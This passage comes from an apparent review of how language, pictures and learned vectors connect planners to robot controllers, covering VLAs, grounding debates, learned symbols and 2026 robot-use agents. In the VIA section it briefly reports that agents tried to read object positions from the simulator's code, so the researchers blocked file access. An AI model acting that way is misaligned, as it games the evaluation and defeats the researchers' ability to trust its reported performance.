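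That alternative had the same architecture and training data, and differed only in learning compressed movement codes instead of sentences. This makes *LAP* one of the better-controlled tests of language in robotics, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because each sentence also reduces the movement to one rounded displacement, while the codes describe the whole path. Separating the two effects would require replacing each sentence with an arbitrary symbol for the same rounded displacement. A version that wrote movements as digits did much worse, hardly moving the arm, but like the codes, it kept the detail that the sentences leave out.

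ZR-0, the model in *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision*, takes a similar approach with longer texts. It learns to write a description of the scene, an assessment of progress and a list of remaining steps, but it writes none of these when it controls a robot. The network that produces movements never had access to the text, so omitting it does not impair control.

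In both models, language improves what the network learns but no longer connects a planner to a controller. A person can't read the plan while the robot works, or correct it by changing a phrase the way one can with RT-H.

### What people leave unsaid

A VLA can follow an instruction only if it contains enough detail. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people recordings of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Instructions for tasks with one movement averaged 9 words and named nearly everything, but those for tasks with three or more movements averaged only 16 words. People wrote instructions like "put all the yellow objects in the left bin", so the listener had to work out which objects those were and how many movements to make.

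Xu and Wu then tested how much each kind of omission lowers performance on 120 simulated tasks, using instructions that a language model generated to follow the patterns in people's writing. The results for π0.5 were as follows.

| Instruction | Success | Loss against a complete instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: names every action, object and destination | 38.0% | – |
| Identifies objects and places by description, as in "the bin on the left" | 35.2% | 2.8 points |
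| States the result instead of the action | 33.5% | 4.5 points |
| Omits the object and destination | 26.9% | 11.1 points |
| States only a purpose, as in "I want the objects sorted by color" | 22.8% | 15.2 points |
| Groups several movements together (54 tasks) | 15.9% | 7.6 points |
| Describes the objects as a set (50 tasks) | 13.1% | 10.4 points |

The last two rows cover only tasks with several movements, on which the policy succeeded 23.5% of the time even with complete instructions. Since each comparison keeps the task and the policy fixed, the drops in success come from the wording. The policy handled words it could resolve by looking, such as "the bin on the left", but did poorly when it had to work out the steps.

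Text planners are good at working out steps, so these results support putting one between the person and the VLA. Giving the VLA the steps one at a time also helped, even when the instruction was already complete. For π0-FAST, a related model, the success rate rose from 8.2% with all the steps in one prompt to 19.5% with a separate prompt for each step.

Returning the arm to its starting position between steps raised π0.5's success by a further 11.8 points. The command "Pick up the blue cup" is the same wherever the previous step left the arm, but the VLA had mostly learned to carry it out from familiar positions. In the terms used earlier, the command is an option that works reliably from only some of the states in which the planner may issue it.

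### Contact, force and timing

Some information is already missing from an image before it is described in words. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave uncertain its weight, its friction and whether it is touching something. For example, a closed gripper doesn't prove that the robot is holding the cup. A planner that receives only captions gets this information only if another component measures it and puts it into words.

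Force is also hard to command. According to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, nearly all learned policies output a position, and a separate motor controller produces whatever force is needed to reach it. If a surface blocks the arm, the arm pushes harder the further it is from its target. For example, if an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, aiming 1 cm below a tabletop makes it press with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, and aiming 2 cm below doubles that. An instruction that gives positions to the nearest centimetre is therefore precise enough for carrying a cup across a room but too coarse for wiping a delicate surface. "Press gently" is no better unless the robot has learned which positions produce a gentle push.

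Timing also limits what a robot can control through sentences. Hi Robot's planner writes a command once a second. According to Zhang and Deng, a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to compute a movement, while motor controllers can adjust as often as 1,000 times a second. A glass that slips from the gripper at a height of 90 cm hits the floor after about 0.43 seconds, usually before the planner can issue another command. Human fingers tighten on a slipping object within about 75 milliseconds, and a robot needs a similar reflex below the level of language.

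### Pictures and learned vectors as subgoals

A planner can also tell the controller what to achieve by generating a picture. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, developed DreamCan, which weighs the same two things as SayCan, namely whether a step is useful and whether the robot can achieve it. It applies them to images instead of phrases:

1. Software scores the frames in recordings of a task by how much progress they show and how easily the robot could get from one to the next.
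2. It selects a short series of frames that balances the two.
3. A video model learns to generate such a series from the current image and an instruction.
4. A small policy moves the robot from each picture to the next, and the video model periodically makes a new plan.

The researchers compared several kinds of subgoal, using the same low-level policy for each. In PushT, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into an exact position. LIBERO-Long consists of longer tasks with household objects.

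| Subgoals | PushT | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Sentences | 62.0% | 75.6% |
| Every frame of a generated video | 70.0% | 84.0% |
| Evenly spaced frames | 72.0% | 82.4% |
| Frames selected by DreamCan | 86.0% | 91.2% |

Subgoals written as sentences made little difference. They did slightly better than no subgoals in PushT, where the four-point gain amounts to two of 50 attempts, and slightly worse in LIBERO-Long. Subgoals given as pictures helped in both. "Rotate the T" doesn't specify where to touch the block or at what angle to stop, but a picture shows the block's position directly.

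Holding the policy fixed makes this a reasonable comparison of subgoals, but the tasks favour pictures because they involve precise positions and the video model learned from recordings of the same kind of task. The low-level policy has only 0.1 billion parameters, but the video model that plans for it has about 5 billion. Finer-grained sentences, closer to those in RT-H, might have narrowed the gap.

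Gao and colleagues also report that DreamCan successfully planned how to push blocks into a line in 86% of cases, against 56% for an older system that plans in language and video. This comparison is weaker because the older system differs in more than its subgoals, and because the success rates are based on the generated pictures, not on running the plans on a robot.

Another alternative is to represent a scene as a learned vector, a list of numbers from inside a neural network. The vector can record positions that a sentence would omit, and the network doesn't have to draw a complete picture. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents LAGO, which turns an instruction into a series of such vectors, each representing what the scene should be like after a given fraction of the task. LAGO then searches for actions whose predicted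 results come close to these vectors, and it makes new vectors as the scene changes.

In simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, LAGO did better than planners given a picture of the final goal. Its advantage was largest on long, curved routes around hazards, where its success rate was more than double that of a policy that imitated the same demonstrations. A distant goal gives little guidance about which way to turn first, so much of the benefit may come from having intermediate steps. Barbeau and colleagues compared LAGO with goal pictures and with methods that score images against a sentence, but neither comparison tests vectors against written subgoals.

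### Choosing an interface

Sentences suit tasks where the hard part is deciding which objects to use and in what order, as long as the controller can find each object and work out the grip itself. They also suit robots that people need to supervise. A person who reads "pick up the blue cup" can stop the robot before it takes the wrong cup, and can correct it without knowing how the arm works. Language also makes it easy to ask for a new combination of familiar steps.

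Pictures are better than text when the exact arrangement matters and the designer has recordings of similar tasks. People can inspect pictures but would find them harder to edit. Vectors avoid the need to draw pictures, but people can't read them, so a mistake in the plan may go unnoticed until the robot moves.

A robot can also combine these interfaces. In one of DreamCan's tests on a real two-armed robot, a sentence named the objects to pack in a box and generated pictures guided the packing. The robot succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts with combinations of objects that it had not packed before. A policy without subgoals never succeeded, and the success rate with evenly spaced pictures was 20%. The real-robot tests didn't include a planner that wrote its subgoals as sentences, so the direct evidence that pictures beat sentences comes from simulation.

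## The objection that building the abstraction is the hard part

In the systems described so far, people made many decisions before the planner wrote any commands. SayCan's designers, for example, decided that finding a sponge was one skill and that the language model should choose among skills of about that size. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to this approach to AI in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). In a classic planning problem, a hungry person is in a room with bananas hanging out of reach. The program receives a few facts, such as that a person can stand on a chair, rather than a photograph of the room. A researcher has already decided that the chair matters and its colour doesn't. Brooks considered this abstraction the hard part of the problem and thought it left the program little to do but search.

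Applied to text environments, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a text environment, objects already have names, somebody has already chosen the relevant facts, and actions already succeed.
2. Finding the objects, choosing the facts and making the actions succeed is much of what intelligence does for an agent with a body.
3. Success in text therefore says little about embodied intelligence.

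### How much the designer has already done

The description of text environments is largely accurate. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, note that designers have almost always given robots at least their symbols. A robot facing a door receives an array of pixels. The pixels don't mark where "closed" ends and "open" begins, or show that the distinction is worth making. In TextWorld, whoever wrote the rule for opening containers had already defined the two states and decided that the distinction was worth making.

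An agent in text may still have to work out which listed facts matter now, but it doesn't have to decide which facts belong on the list. In the GroundAct tests, for example, a complete list of facts made one model worse at noticing that it needed help.

In some environments, text is also the real means of acting. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposes studying agents in operating systems and databases. An agent there can delete a file by typing a command, with no separate controller needed to carry it out. People designed the files and commands, but for users rather than for an experiment. The article argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that software is cheaper to experiment with. This is a good defence of studying agents that will work on computers, but it leaves open whether an agent that can manage files could also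 do physical tasks such as tidying a kitchen.

### Whether the missing part is harder

The best-known argument that sensing and moving are difficult comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players when someone typed in the moves. But Moravec (1991) observed in *The Universal Robot* that robotics could produce only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces. He estimated that ordinary computers were a million times more capable than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while deliberate reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so people find reasoning hard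 even though it needs relatively little computation.

Moravec compared reasoning with sensing and moving, whereas Brooks's complaint was about abstraction. These are different problems, since a robot with excellent eyes and hands could still fail to recognise that the size of a pot matters.

Moravec also saw a use for research on pure reasoning. He expected robots to develop perception and movement first, then a simulator of their surroundings. The simulator would hold tidy facts, such as whether a knife is on the countertop, and a reasoning program developed separately could use them. This is close to having a state estimator supply facts to a text planner.

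Brooks preferred to build robots that reacted directly to what they sensed, without a central description of the world. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount this way if its senses respond to the properties that matter for its tasks. But he argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. A designer who tunes a robot's sensors to those properties has already done some of the abstraction, so building a robot doesn't by itself remove the researcher's help with it.

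Even if abstraction is the hard part, an agent with a body still has to plan, so success in text may be necessary but not sufficient. How much a text score can predict varies widely. On ALFWorld, BUTLER and GPT-4o each had a success rate with images that was 29% of their rate with text, while for RoboAgent it was 83%. All three still had ready-made commands.

### Meaning and performance

Some critics argue that text-only systems don't understand their words. Others argue that these systems won't act competently in the world. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the other.

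In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols that the person can't read. A code-breaker might eventually succeed by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world, but someone learning a first language this way would have nothing to draw on. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in that second position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

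His proposed solution builds meaning up from the senses:

1. The system keeps analog copies of what reaches its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another.
2. It learns detectors for the features that separate horses from everything they could be confused with.
3. The word "horse" becomes the name of whatever the detector picks out.
4. Grounded names can then combine into descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". A system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

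The last step allows much learning from text, as long as the basic words are already grounded. But Harnad rejects the idea that thinking is a self-contained symbol module that engineers need only connect to cameras and motors. He says this "trivializes the symbol grounding problem", because picking out the things that symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition. BUTLER has roughly the design he criticises, with a text policy connected to a separate detector and controller.

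High scores can't refute Harnad's claim about meaning. The agents in the hashing experiment, for example, scored no worse on average when random numbers replaced the words. Conversely, a robot that reliably connects the word "pot" to pots may still plan badly.

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, connect the two claims. They argue that language gets its meaning from a shared experience of the world, and they describe five widening "World Scopes" from which a system might learn: a curated collection of text, the internet, perception, embodiment and social life. They predict that a system trained on internet text, if asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana, might know that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how they compare in size, texture or firmness. A system that also had images might misjudge how much force each can take. One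 that had handled the objects would know that an orange feels like a baseball but, like a banana, has a peel and can be eaten.

The predictions about how models trained on text would perform look too pessimistic. Current language models can discuss an orange's texture and firmness at length, though that doesn't show that they have the kind of meaning Bisk and colleagues had in mind. It is also imperfect evidence about text alone, since many current models have learned from images too. Bisk and colleagues also thought training on more text was reaching diminishing returns. They noted that making a model ten times larger had added only 8 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, and left a quarter of it unsolved. The later gains on disguised planning problems, described earlier, show that language models still had much room to improve.

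Text environments don't fit neatly into the five scopes. Bisk and colleagues say that a system that only watches can't test a hypothesis by acting, for example by throwing a ceramic plate and a paper plate to see which makes the better frisbee. An agent in a text game can act but perceives nothing. It could learn which plate flies better only if the game's designer had written rules for how plates fly.

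Experiments can settle only the performance claim. The next section covers a more direct test of it, in which language models control robots without a ready-made list of skills.

### Reasons to study a simplified world

Defenders of text environments can reply that every science isolates variables. Physicists first study falling objects without air resistance, and nobody concludes that they learn little about real objects this way. This works because they can add drag to the equations later without changing the term for gravity. The reply is stronger for some text experiments than others, because it requires the planning problem to stay the same when a body is added back. That roughly holds for remembering where the towels are. It fails when a milk carton blocks the mustard, because the robot then needs a different plan.

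People also simplify the world to plan. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) models this as a trade-off between the value of the plan a simplified picture leads to and the number of things the person has to keep in mind. When people planned routes through mazes, they were more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include. This supports the idea that planning usually works on a reduced description, but it also gives Brooks some support, because the participants did the reducing themselves. However, the obstacles were already distinct shapes on a screen, so the experiment shows how people select from objects, not how they divide a scene into objects.

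Another reply is that people with bodies wrote the text language models learn from. Their recipes, repair manuals and complaints about broken mugs contain a great deal of physical knowledge, which models can learn without touching anything. But people leave out what they expect everyone to know, which Bisk and colleagues call reporting bias. This is probably why the models' plans for "serve a meal" left out the plate. And as noted earlier, general knowledge of kitchens isn't enough to tell whether a particular pot will fit.

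None of these replies shows that a machine could do the abstraction itself. Research on learned abstractions addresses that directly.

### Deriving symbols from skills

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez start from a planner's need to determine whether the robot can carry out a given sequence of skills. They treat each skill as an option, in the sense defined earlier, and a symbol as the name of a set of detailed states together with a test for membership in that set.

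Suppose a plan consists of skill o₁ followed by skill o₂, and the robot may start in any state in the set Z. Let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of states in which the two skills can start. The plan is certain to be executable exactly when

Z ⊆ I₁ and Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I₂

where Im(Z, o₁) is the set of states in which the robot might find itself after using o₁ from somewhere in Z. Every state the robot might be in has to allow the next skill, so a partial overlap isn't enough. If opening a cupboard sometimes leaves the door half shut, and the robot can't reach in past a half-shut door, the plan isn't certain to work.

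The same check works for plans of any length, so a planner needs symbols for where each skill can start and a way to calculate where it can end. These are sufficient because they correctly determine whether any plan can be carried out, and necessary because any other correct test would have to give the same answers and so express the same conditions. The symbols therefore follow from the robot's skills, and a designer doesn't have to guess them.

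Calculating which states a skill can end in may be very hard in general, but it is manageable when the skill changes only a few things and leaves them in much the same condition whatever the starting state. Picking up a bottle, for example, changes the arm and the bottle but not the rest of the room.

The researchers tested a probabilistic version on a two-armed robot in a room with a cupboard, a cooler and a bottle. Nobody wrote the following constraints into a planner. The light inside the cupboard was so bright that the robot couldn't detect the bottle until the light was switched off. The robot needed both hands free to open either container, and the open cupboard door blocked the light switch.

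The robot derived its symbols for picking up the bottle from the cupboard as follows:

1. The researchers programmed a pick-up skill, which could run when the robot could see and reach a marker on the bottle.
2. Before and after each use of a skill, the robot recorded its position, its joint angles and a compressed 3D map of the two containers, 30 numbers in all. It also recorded which skills could run at that moment.
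3. Software grouped the records by what had changed. Taking the bottle from the cupboard and taking it from the cooler had different starting conditions and effects, so it treated them as separate skills.
4. A classifier learned to tell the states where the cupboard version could run from those where it couldn't. Another model learned the range of states in which the skill left the robot.
5. The software named the sets of states that skills could produce and found the combination of names that satisfied the classifier.

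The result was a rule with five conditions.

| Name generated by the software | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| symbol1 | The robot is in front of the cupboard |
| symbol3 | The arms are in their resting position, so the robot isn't holding anything |
| symbol5 | The cupboard is open |
| symbol6 | The light switch is in the "off" position |
| symbol11 | The bottle isn't in the cooler |

If all five hold, the rule gives the skill a 94% chance of putting the bottle in the robot's hand. The researchers wrote the interpretations in the right-hand column. The robot had only a set of 3D maps in which the switch was upright, with no concept of light. It also had no symbol for a bottle in the cupboard, because a bottle that was in neither the cooler nor the gripper had to be there.

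With the learned rules, a standard planner took 5 milliseconds to work out how to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard. The robot opened the cooler, went to the cupboard, turned off the light and opened the door, then returned to the cooler for the bottle. It had to open both containers first because it couldn't open anything while holding the bottle.

This method could also fix the text version of the potato task. If the skill "put pot in microwave" can't start with a large pot, the classifier has to separate large pots from small ones, and the robot learns a symbol for "fits" from its own experience. But its records must include the pot's size and examples of both large and small pots.

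### Who supplies the skills

The researchers still programmed the skills and the checks for whether each could run, placed markers on the objects, and chose the 167 skill executions by hand so that the data covered every situation. Some of the learned rules were also wrong. Compression had distorted one of the maps, so one rule gave driving to the cupboard about a 4% chance of flipping the light switch.

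A defender of Brooks could say that the programmer still does the abstraction when designing the skills. Whoever programs "pick up bottle" has already decided that the bottle is an object worth grasping. If the symbols are derived from the skills, the programmer doesn't have to choose which facts to represent, but must still choose the actions.

The right facts also depend on the robot's body. The rule for opening the cupboard requires free hands because the robot uses one arm to pull the door and the other to push it fully open. A robot that could do this with one hand would need a different rule. So no single text environment can have exactly the right conditions for every robot.

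Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, proposed learning skills as well as symbols. The agent learns some skills and builds symbols for planning with them. These symbols define a simpler problem, in which the agent can learn larger skills and build symbols for those in turn. Both the actions and the states become more abstract with each round. The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) starts with the symbols instead. It derives them from recordings of movements, uses them to divide a task into simpler parts, and trains a neural network to carry out each part. The paper describes this as the first system to learn both relational symbols and the matching skills from raw demonstrations.

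Reusing the symbols in a new room is also difficult. *Learning Portable Representations* identifies lack of generality as a major shortcoming of the 2018 method, because the symbols are tied to the task in which the robot learned them. The rule for the cupboard refers to particular positions in one room, whereas a person who has learned that a bright light can hide a bottle would expect the same in another kitchen.

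### Letting a model propose the facts

A vision-language model already has words for many distinctions that hold across kitchens. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, use such a model to suggest predicates, which are statements with blanks for objects, such as "nothing is on top of [table]". Their method, pix2pred, has four steps:

1. People record a few demonstrations from their own point of view, with the name of the skill used at each step. The model looks at the images and proposes facts that might matter, usually giving more than 100 different predicates.
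2. The model judges whether each predicate is true in each image.
3. A search program adds predicates one at a time, keeping those that most improve planning on the demonstrations. It tends to reject predicates that the model judges inconsistently.
4. In a new scene, the model judges the chosen predicates from the camera images, and a conventional planner finds a sequence of skills.

They tested this on Spot, the legged robot, with six demonstrations of clearing and wiping tables and ten of operating a juicer. The test scenes had new objects, rooms and goals. The method produced a correct plan in all 15 table tests and in 10 of the 15 juicer tests. A vision-language model that received the same demonstrations and planned directly was correct in 11 of the table tests and 5 of the juicer tests.

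The advantage of pix2pred came largely from recombining what the demonstrations showed. In a simulated burger kitchen, about half the tests began with the robot already holding something, which never happened in training. The model that planned directly tried to pick up the next item anyway. Pix2pred had invented a predicate for an empty hand, so its planner had the robot put down the item it was holding.

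Choosing among the proposed predicates was essential. When Athalye and colleagues kept all of them, the system failed completely. When the vision-language model chose them, it included redundant ones, such as both "raw" and "cooked" for a patty, and the system did consistently worse. The model could therefore use its knowledge of language to suggest an abstraction, but it needed evidence about what helped planning to settle on one.

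Every failure on the real robot came from misjudging a predicate in the new scene. Small error rates in these judgments add up, as they do over the steps of a plan. The experiments used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. Errors are also more likely when one predicate combines several conditions. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) therefore breaks complex predicates into rules over simpler ones. For example, a system could ask whether a table is empty and whether the robot is holding a cloth, instead of asking whether the table is ready to wipe.

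*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) reduces the input to one demonstration, a task description, a list of objects and the names of the available actions. A vision-language model writes the predicates and the rules for each action. A parser checks the notation for errors, and a planner checks that the goal is achievable and not already true at the start. The model compares the starting facts with the first image and the plan with the task description. The robot then executes the plan, and the model uses any failure to correct the rules.

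Some facts aren't visible in an image. An engine can look exactly the same before and after an oil change, for example, so the model can use tools that measure geometry and keep track of what has happened. The system succeeded in 93.3% of simulated engine-maintenance and household tests, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative. But its demonstrations included the exact positions of all relevant objects, which a robot in an ordinary kitchen would have to estimate.

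People still supply the objects and skills in most of this work. Athalye and colleagues wrote an unambiguous description of each object by hand and assumed that all of them were visible. *TANDEM* (2026) partly solves the problem of missing skills. A vision-language model generates actions that a person carries out by remote control, along with any predicates they require, such as whether a box is open. The planner can then combine the robot's skills with the person's help, and the person needs to demonstrate only what the robot can't yet do.

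These results considerably weaken the objection as it applies to choosing relevant facts, because the systems chose them when given a handful of demonstrations, in scenes that differed from those in training. The objection remains stronger for finding the objects and making the actions succeed.

### Predicting the next description

An agent can also learn how a text environment changes without anyone giving it the rules. A text world model takes a state and a possible action and predicts a description of what comes next. Given a closed fridge and the command "open fridge", it might produce "The fridge is open. Inside, you see an egg." *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys two ways to build such a model. A language model can make each prediction itself, or it can write a program that makes the predictions.

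An agent can use these predictions to compare actions before trying any of them, search longer sequences, or reject an action that would cause damage. It can also practise inside the model. In one study in the survey, agents trained on 1,000 attempts generated by a world model did as well as agents trained on 1,000 attempts from the real environment.

The survey cites one-step prediction accuracy of about 99% on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld for models trained on tens of thousands of recorded attempts. But errors add up over longer plans. At 99% accuracy, 30 independent predictions are all correct only 74% of the time.

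In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. The most common problem Li and colleagues describe is drift, in which an agent in training reaches situations the world model never learned about, and the model produces responses that no real environment would give. Designers can limit this by storing the state in a database or writing the rules as code, so that an object can't silently disappear between one description and the next. Free text is easier for a language model to produce but does less to keep its predictions consistent.

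A learned world model removes the need to write the rules by hand, but it usually keeps the vocabulary of the descriptions it learned from. Its accuracy on ALFWorld measures how well it matches ALFWorld's text engine, where any pot fits into any microwave. Even a model that predicted the engine perfectly would therefore predict that a pot too large for a real microwave fits inside.

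## Language models that write the movements themselves

In most of the systems described so far, a language model chose among skills that people had already trained or programmed into the robot. In 2026, the strongest general-purpose models became good enough at controlling robots to work without those ready-made skills. The model looks at camera images, writes either a position for the robot's hand or a short program, looks at the result and tries again. Researchers call this a robot-use agent, after the computer-use agents that look at a screen and decide where to click.

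*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports an early test of GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, about three percentage points more than the best public policy. It managed some tasks that every public policy nearly always failed, but never succeeded at others that the best of them often completed.

Much of the weakness was in the harness, the software that passes images to the model and its commands to the robot. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same model and changed only the harness. The new harness keeps every image from the attempt, stops each movement early so that the model can check a new image, reports touch feedback from the fingers, adds estimated distances and lets the model run code. With these changes, the model succeeded in 43.3% of 111 episodes covering the same 42 tasks.

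### One grasp, step by step

In one RoboDojo task, the robot has to put three tubes into a rack. The final version of JustRUA handled the first tube like this:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, a description of the task, images from the robot's head and both wrists, and the measured positions of the arms.
2. The model finds the left tube in the head camera's image and picks out a few pixels along it.
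3. It writes a short program to turn those pixels into positions. The camera is 0.526 m above the table. The line of sight through one of the pixels goes 0.446 m to the left and 0.715 m forward for every metre it drops, so it meets the table 0.23 m to the left of the camera and 0.38 m in front of it.
4. The model writes a target for the left gripper, consisting of a position, an orientation and an opening. The position is 1.2 mm from the centre line it has calculated for the tube.
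5. A conventional motion planner works out how to turn the joints. The harness runs at most 20 control steps of each movement, about 0.8 seconds, and then sends new images.
6. After closing the gripper, the model checks the finger sensors. In one grasp from this task, it had asked for an opening of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fingers stopped at 0.44 and pressed with about 25 newtons on each side, so they were holding something.

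If the fingers had closed completely, that would have indicated a miss, and the model could have tried again from the new images. The 1.2 mm shows only that the command matched the model's own calculation, since the tube's true position may have differed slightly.

The model later located the holes in the rack by combining the views from two cameras. It placed all three tubes after 57 decisions, using 496 of the 500 control steps the benchmark allows. On the same layout, a version with estimated distances but no ability to run code scored 40 out of 100.

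In a text game, the command "take tube" would replace all six steps. The task was nearly as simple for SayCan's language model, because the robot already had a skill for picking things up. A robot-use agent has to work out where the tube is, where to hold it and whether the grasp succeeded.

In return, it can do things that nobody listed in advance. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VIA*, had a real robot wipe a mark off a table. When holding the wipe didn't clean the mark properly, the robot dropped the wipe on the table and pushed it around with a closed gripper. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, cited earlier for its navigation results, describes a two-armed robot putting a flower into a vase. The arm holding the flower couldn't get a view of the vase's mouth, so the model moved the other arm until that arm's wrist camera could.

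A target position is still an option as defined earlier, because the planner supplies the policy and the movement stops at the target or after 20 steps. But there is now an option for every position the hand can reach, so the model, rather than a designer, determines which movements are worth making.

### Results on robot arms

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents even less help, with no ready-made skills for finding or grasping objects. The agent gets a terminal on the robot's computer, some documentation and a few example programs. Through the terminal it can use ROS 2, the standard software for reading a robot's sensors and running its motors. It saves camera images as files, writes programs to measure what is in them and sends commands to the motors.

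| Simulated benchmark | Attempts | Success with Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaP-Bench: seven tasks for one or two arms | 700 | 99.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO: household tasks with altered positions or instructions | 800 | 87.0% |
| RoboCasa365: kitchen tasks with several parts, of kinds absent from the benchmark's training data | 160 | 28.1% |

CaP-Bench, introduced by Fu and colleagues, tests agents that write robot programs. Programs written by human experts succeed in 82.6% of attempts, and the best earlier agent in the comparison succeeded in 81.0%. That agent and two others used libraries of hand-made commands. OpenRUA's largest lead over these three agents was in fitting a nut onto a peg, where it scored 100% and they scored between 0% and 9%. Chu and colleagues explain that the libraries gave no access to force readings, which OpenRUA's agent used to feel the nut into place. This is an example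 of ready-made commands leaving out information that a task requires. However, the earlier agents also used older models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the hand-made commands.

The RoboCasa365 result is less impressive than the other two, but OpenRUA did about equally well on kinds of task that were in the benchmark's training data (26.3%) and kinds that were not (28.1%). RLDX-1, a policy trained on robot data, fell from 21.3% to 5.0%. A trained policy can still beat OpenRUA if it can draw on experience gathered before the test. One such policy, GR00T N1.5, reached 42.1% on the unseen kinds of task with that experience and 0.2% without it.

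VIA lets the model check a position before the robot moves by drawing a virtual gripper over the camera view. The model can move and turn this gripper any number of times, with a new picture each time, and the real arm moves only when the model accepts the position. Hu and colleagues tested three successively stronger OpenAI models on six simulated tasks, with ten attempts per task, and the models succeeded in 38%, 73% and 100% of attempts. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, still succeeded in 93% of attempts without the virtual gripper, so the interface helped it much less than it helped the weaker models. The researchers had to block access to files because agents sometimes tried to read the objects' exact positions from the simulator's code.

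Results on real robots varied widely by task. With VIA, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts on a mobile robot, at tasks such as folding a towel and putting a toy in a drawer. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested the model on eight robots without first training it to use them. The model succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects, 9 of 23 at navigating and searching, and none of 11 at inserting a plug.

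### Where the attempts go wrong

A success rate doesn't show whether a model chose the wrong object or missed the right one. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-6 Astra's individual actions across 12 benchmarks. The model had to write down what it intended each command to do, such as close the gripper on a cup. A second copy of the model compared this intention with images from before and after the action, and classified any failure. On 400 actions that people had also labelled, the second copy agreed with them about the outcome 79% of the time and, for failed actions, about the cause 81% of the time.

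Only 0.2% of the failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order, judged against the agent's own stated intention. If the agent had planned to pick up the wrong cup and done so, the action would have counted as a success. The figure shows that the agent nearly always acted on the object it meant to, but it doesn't measure how good its plans were.

Most failures were physical. Grasping was the most common problem on nine of the ten benchmarks without touch sensing, and three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed. It typically caught only the rim of the object or closed just beside it. On tasks that required a tight fit, the agent usually gripped the part but couldn't line it up.

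Retrying helped a great deal. About half of the successful episodes included at least one failed action, and the agent eventually recovered from 58% of its failures. But it recovered from only about a third of alignment failures, and extra attempts did little to change that. Retrying works when a grasp failed by chance, but less often when the model can't judge the last few millimetres.

Chu and colleagues analysed 413 failed episodes from OpenRUA's tests and attributed 98 to success conditions that the instruction left out or contradicted. In 14 of these, for example, the robot pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 mm when the benchmark required more than 140 mm. Another 100 failures came from the agent's own errors in seeing, moving or waiting. In most of the rest, the agent ran out of time dealing with undocumented behaviour, such as a freezer door that swung shut, or the task required more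 than the robot could grip, reach or push.

### A simulated humanoid

A humanoid must also walk, balance and use two hands with fingers. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test with a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

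GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode.

The models did much worse at the household chores, each of which would be a single command in a text game. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

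### How detailed the commands should be

These agents differ in what they write, from the angle of each joint to the name of a whole skill. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao et al., 2026) compared several levels of detail with GPT-6 Astra on 20 simulated tabletop tasks, with three attempts at each task. At the most detailed level, the commands specified the angle of every joint. The model succeeded in 20.0% of attempts when it had to work out the angles itself, and in 43.3% when it could use inverse kinematics, a standard calculation of the joint angles that put the hand in a given place.

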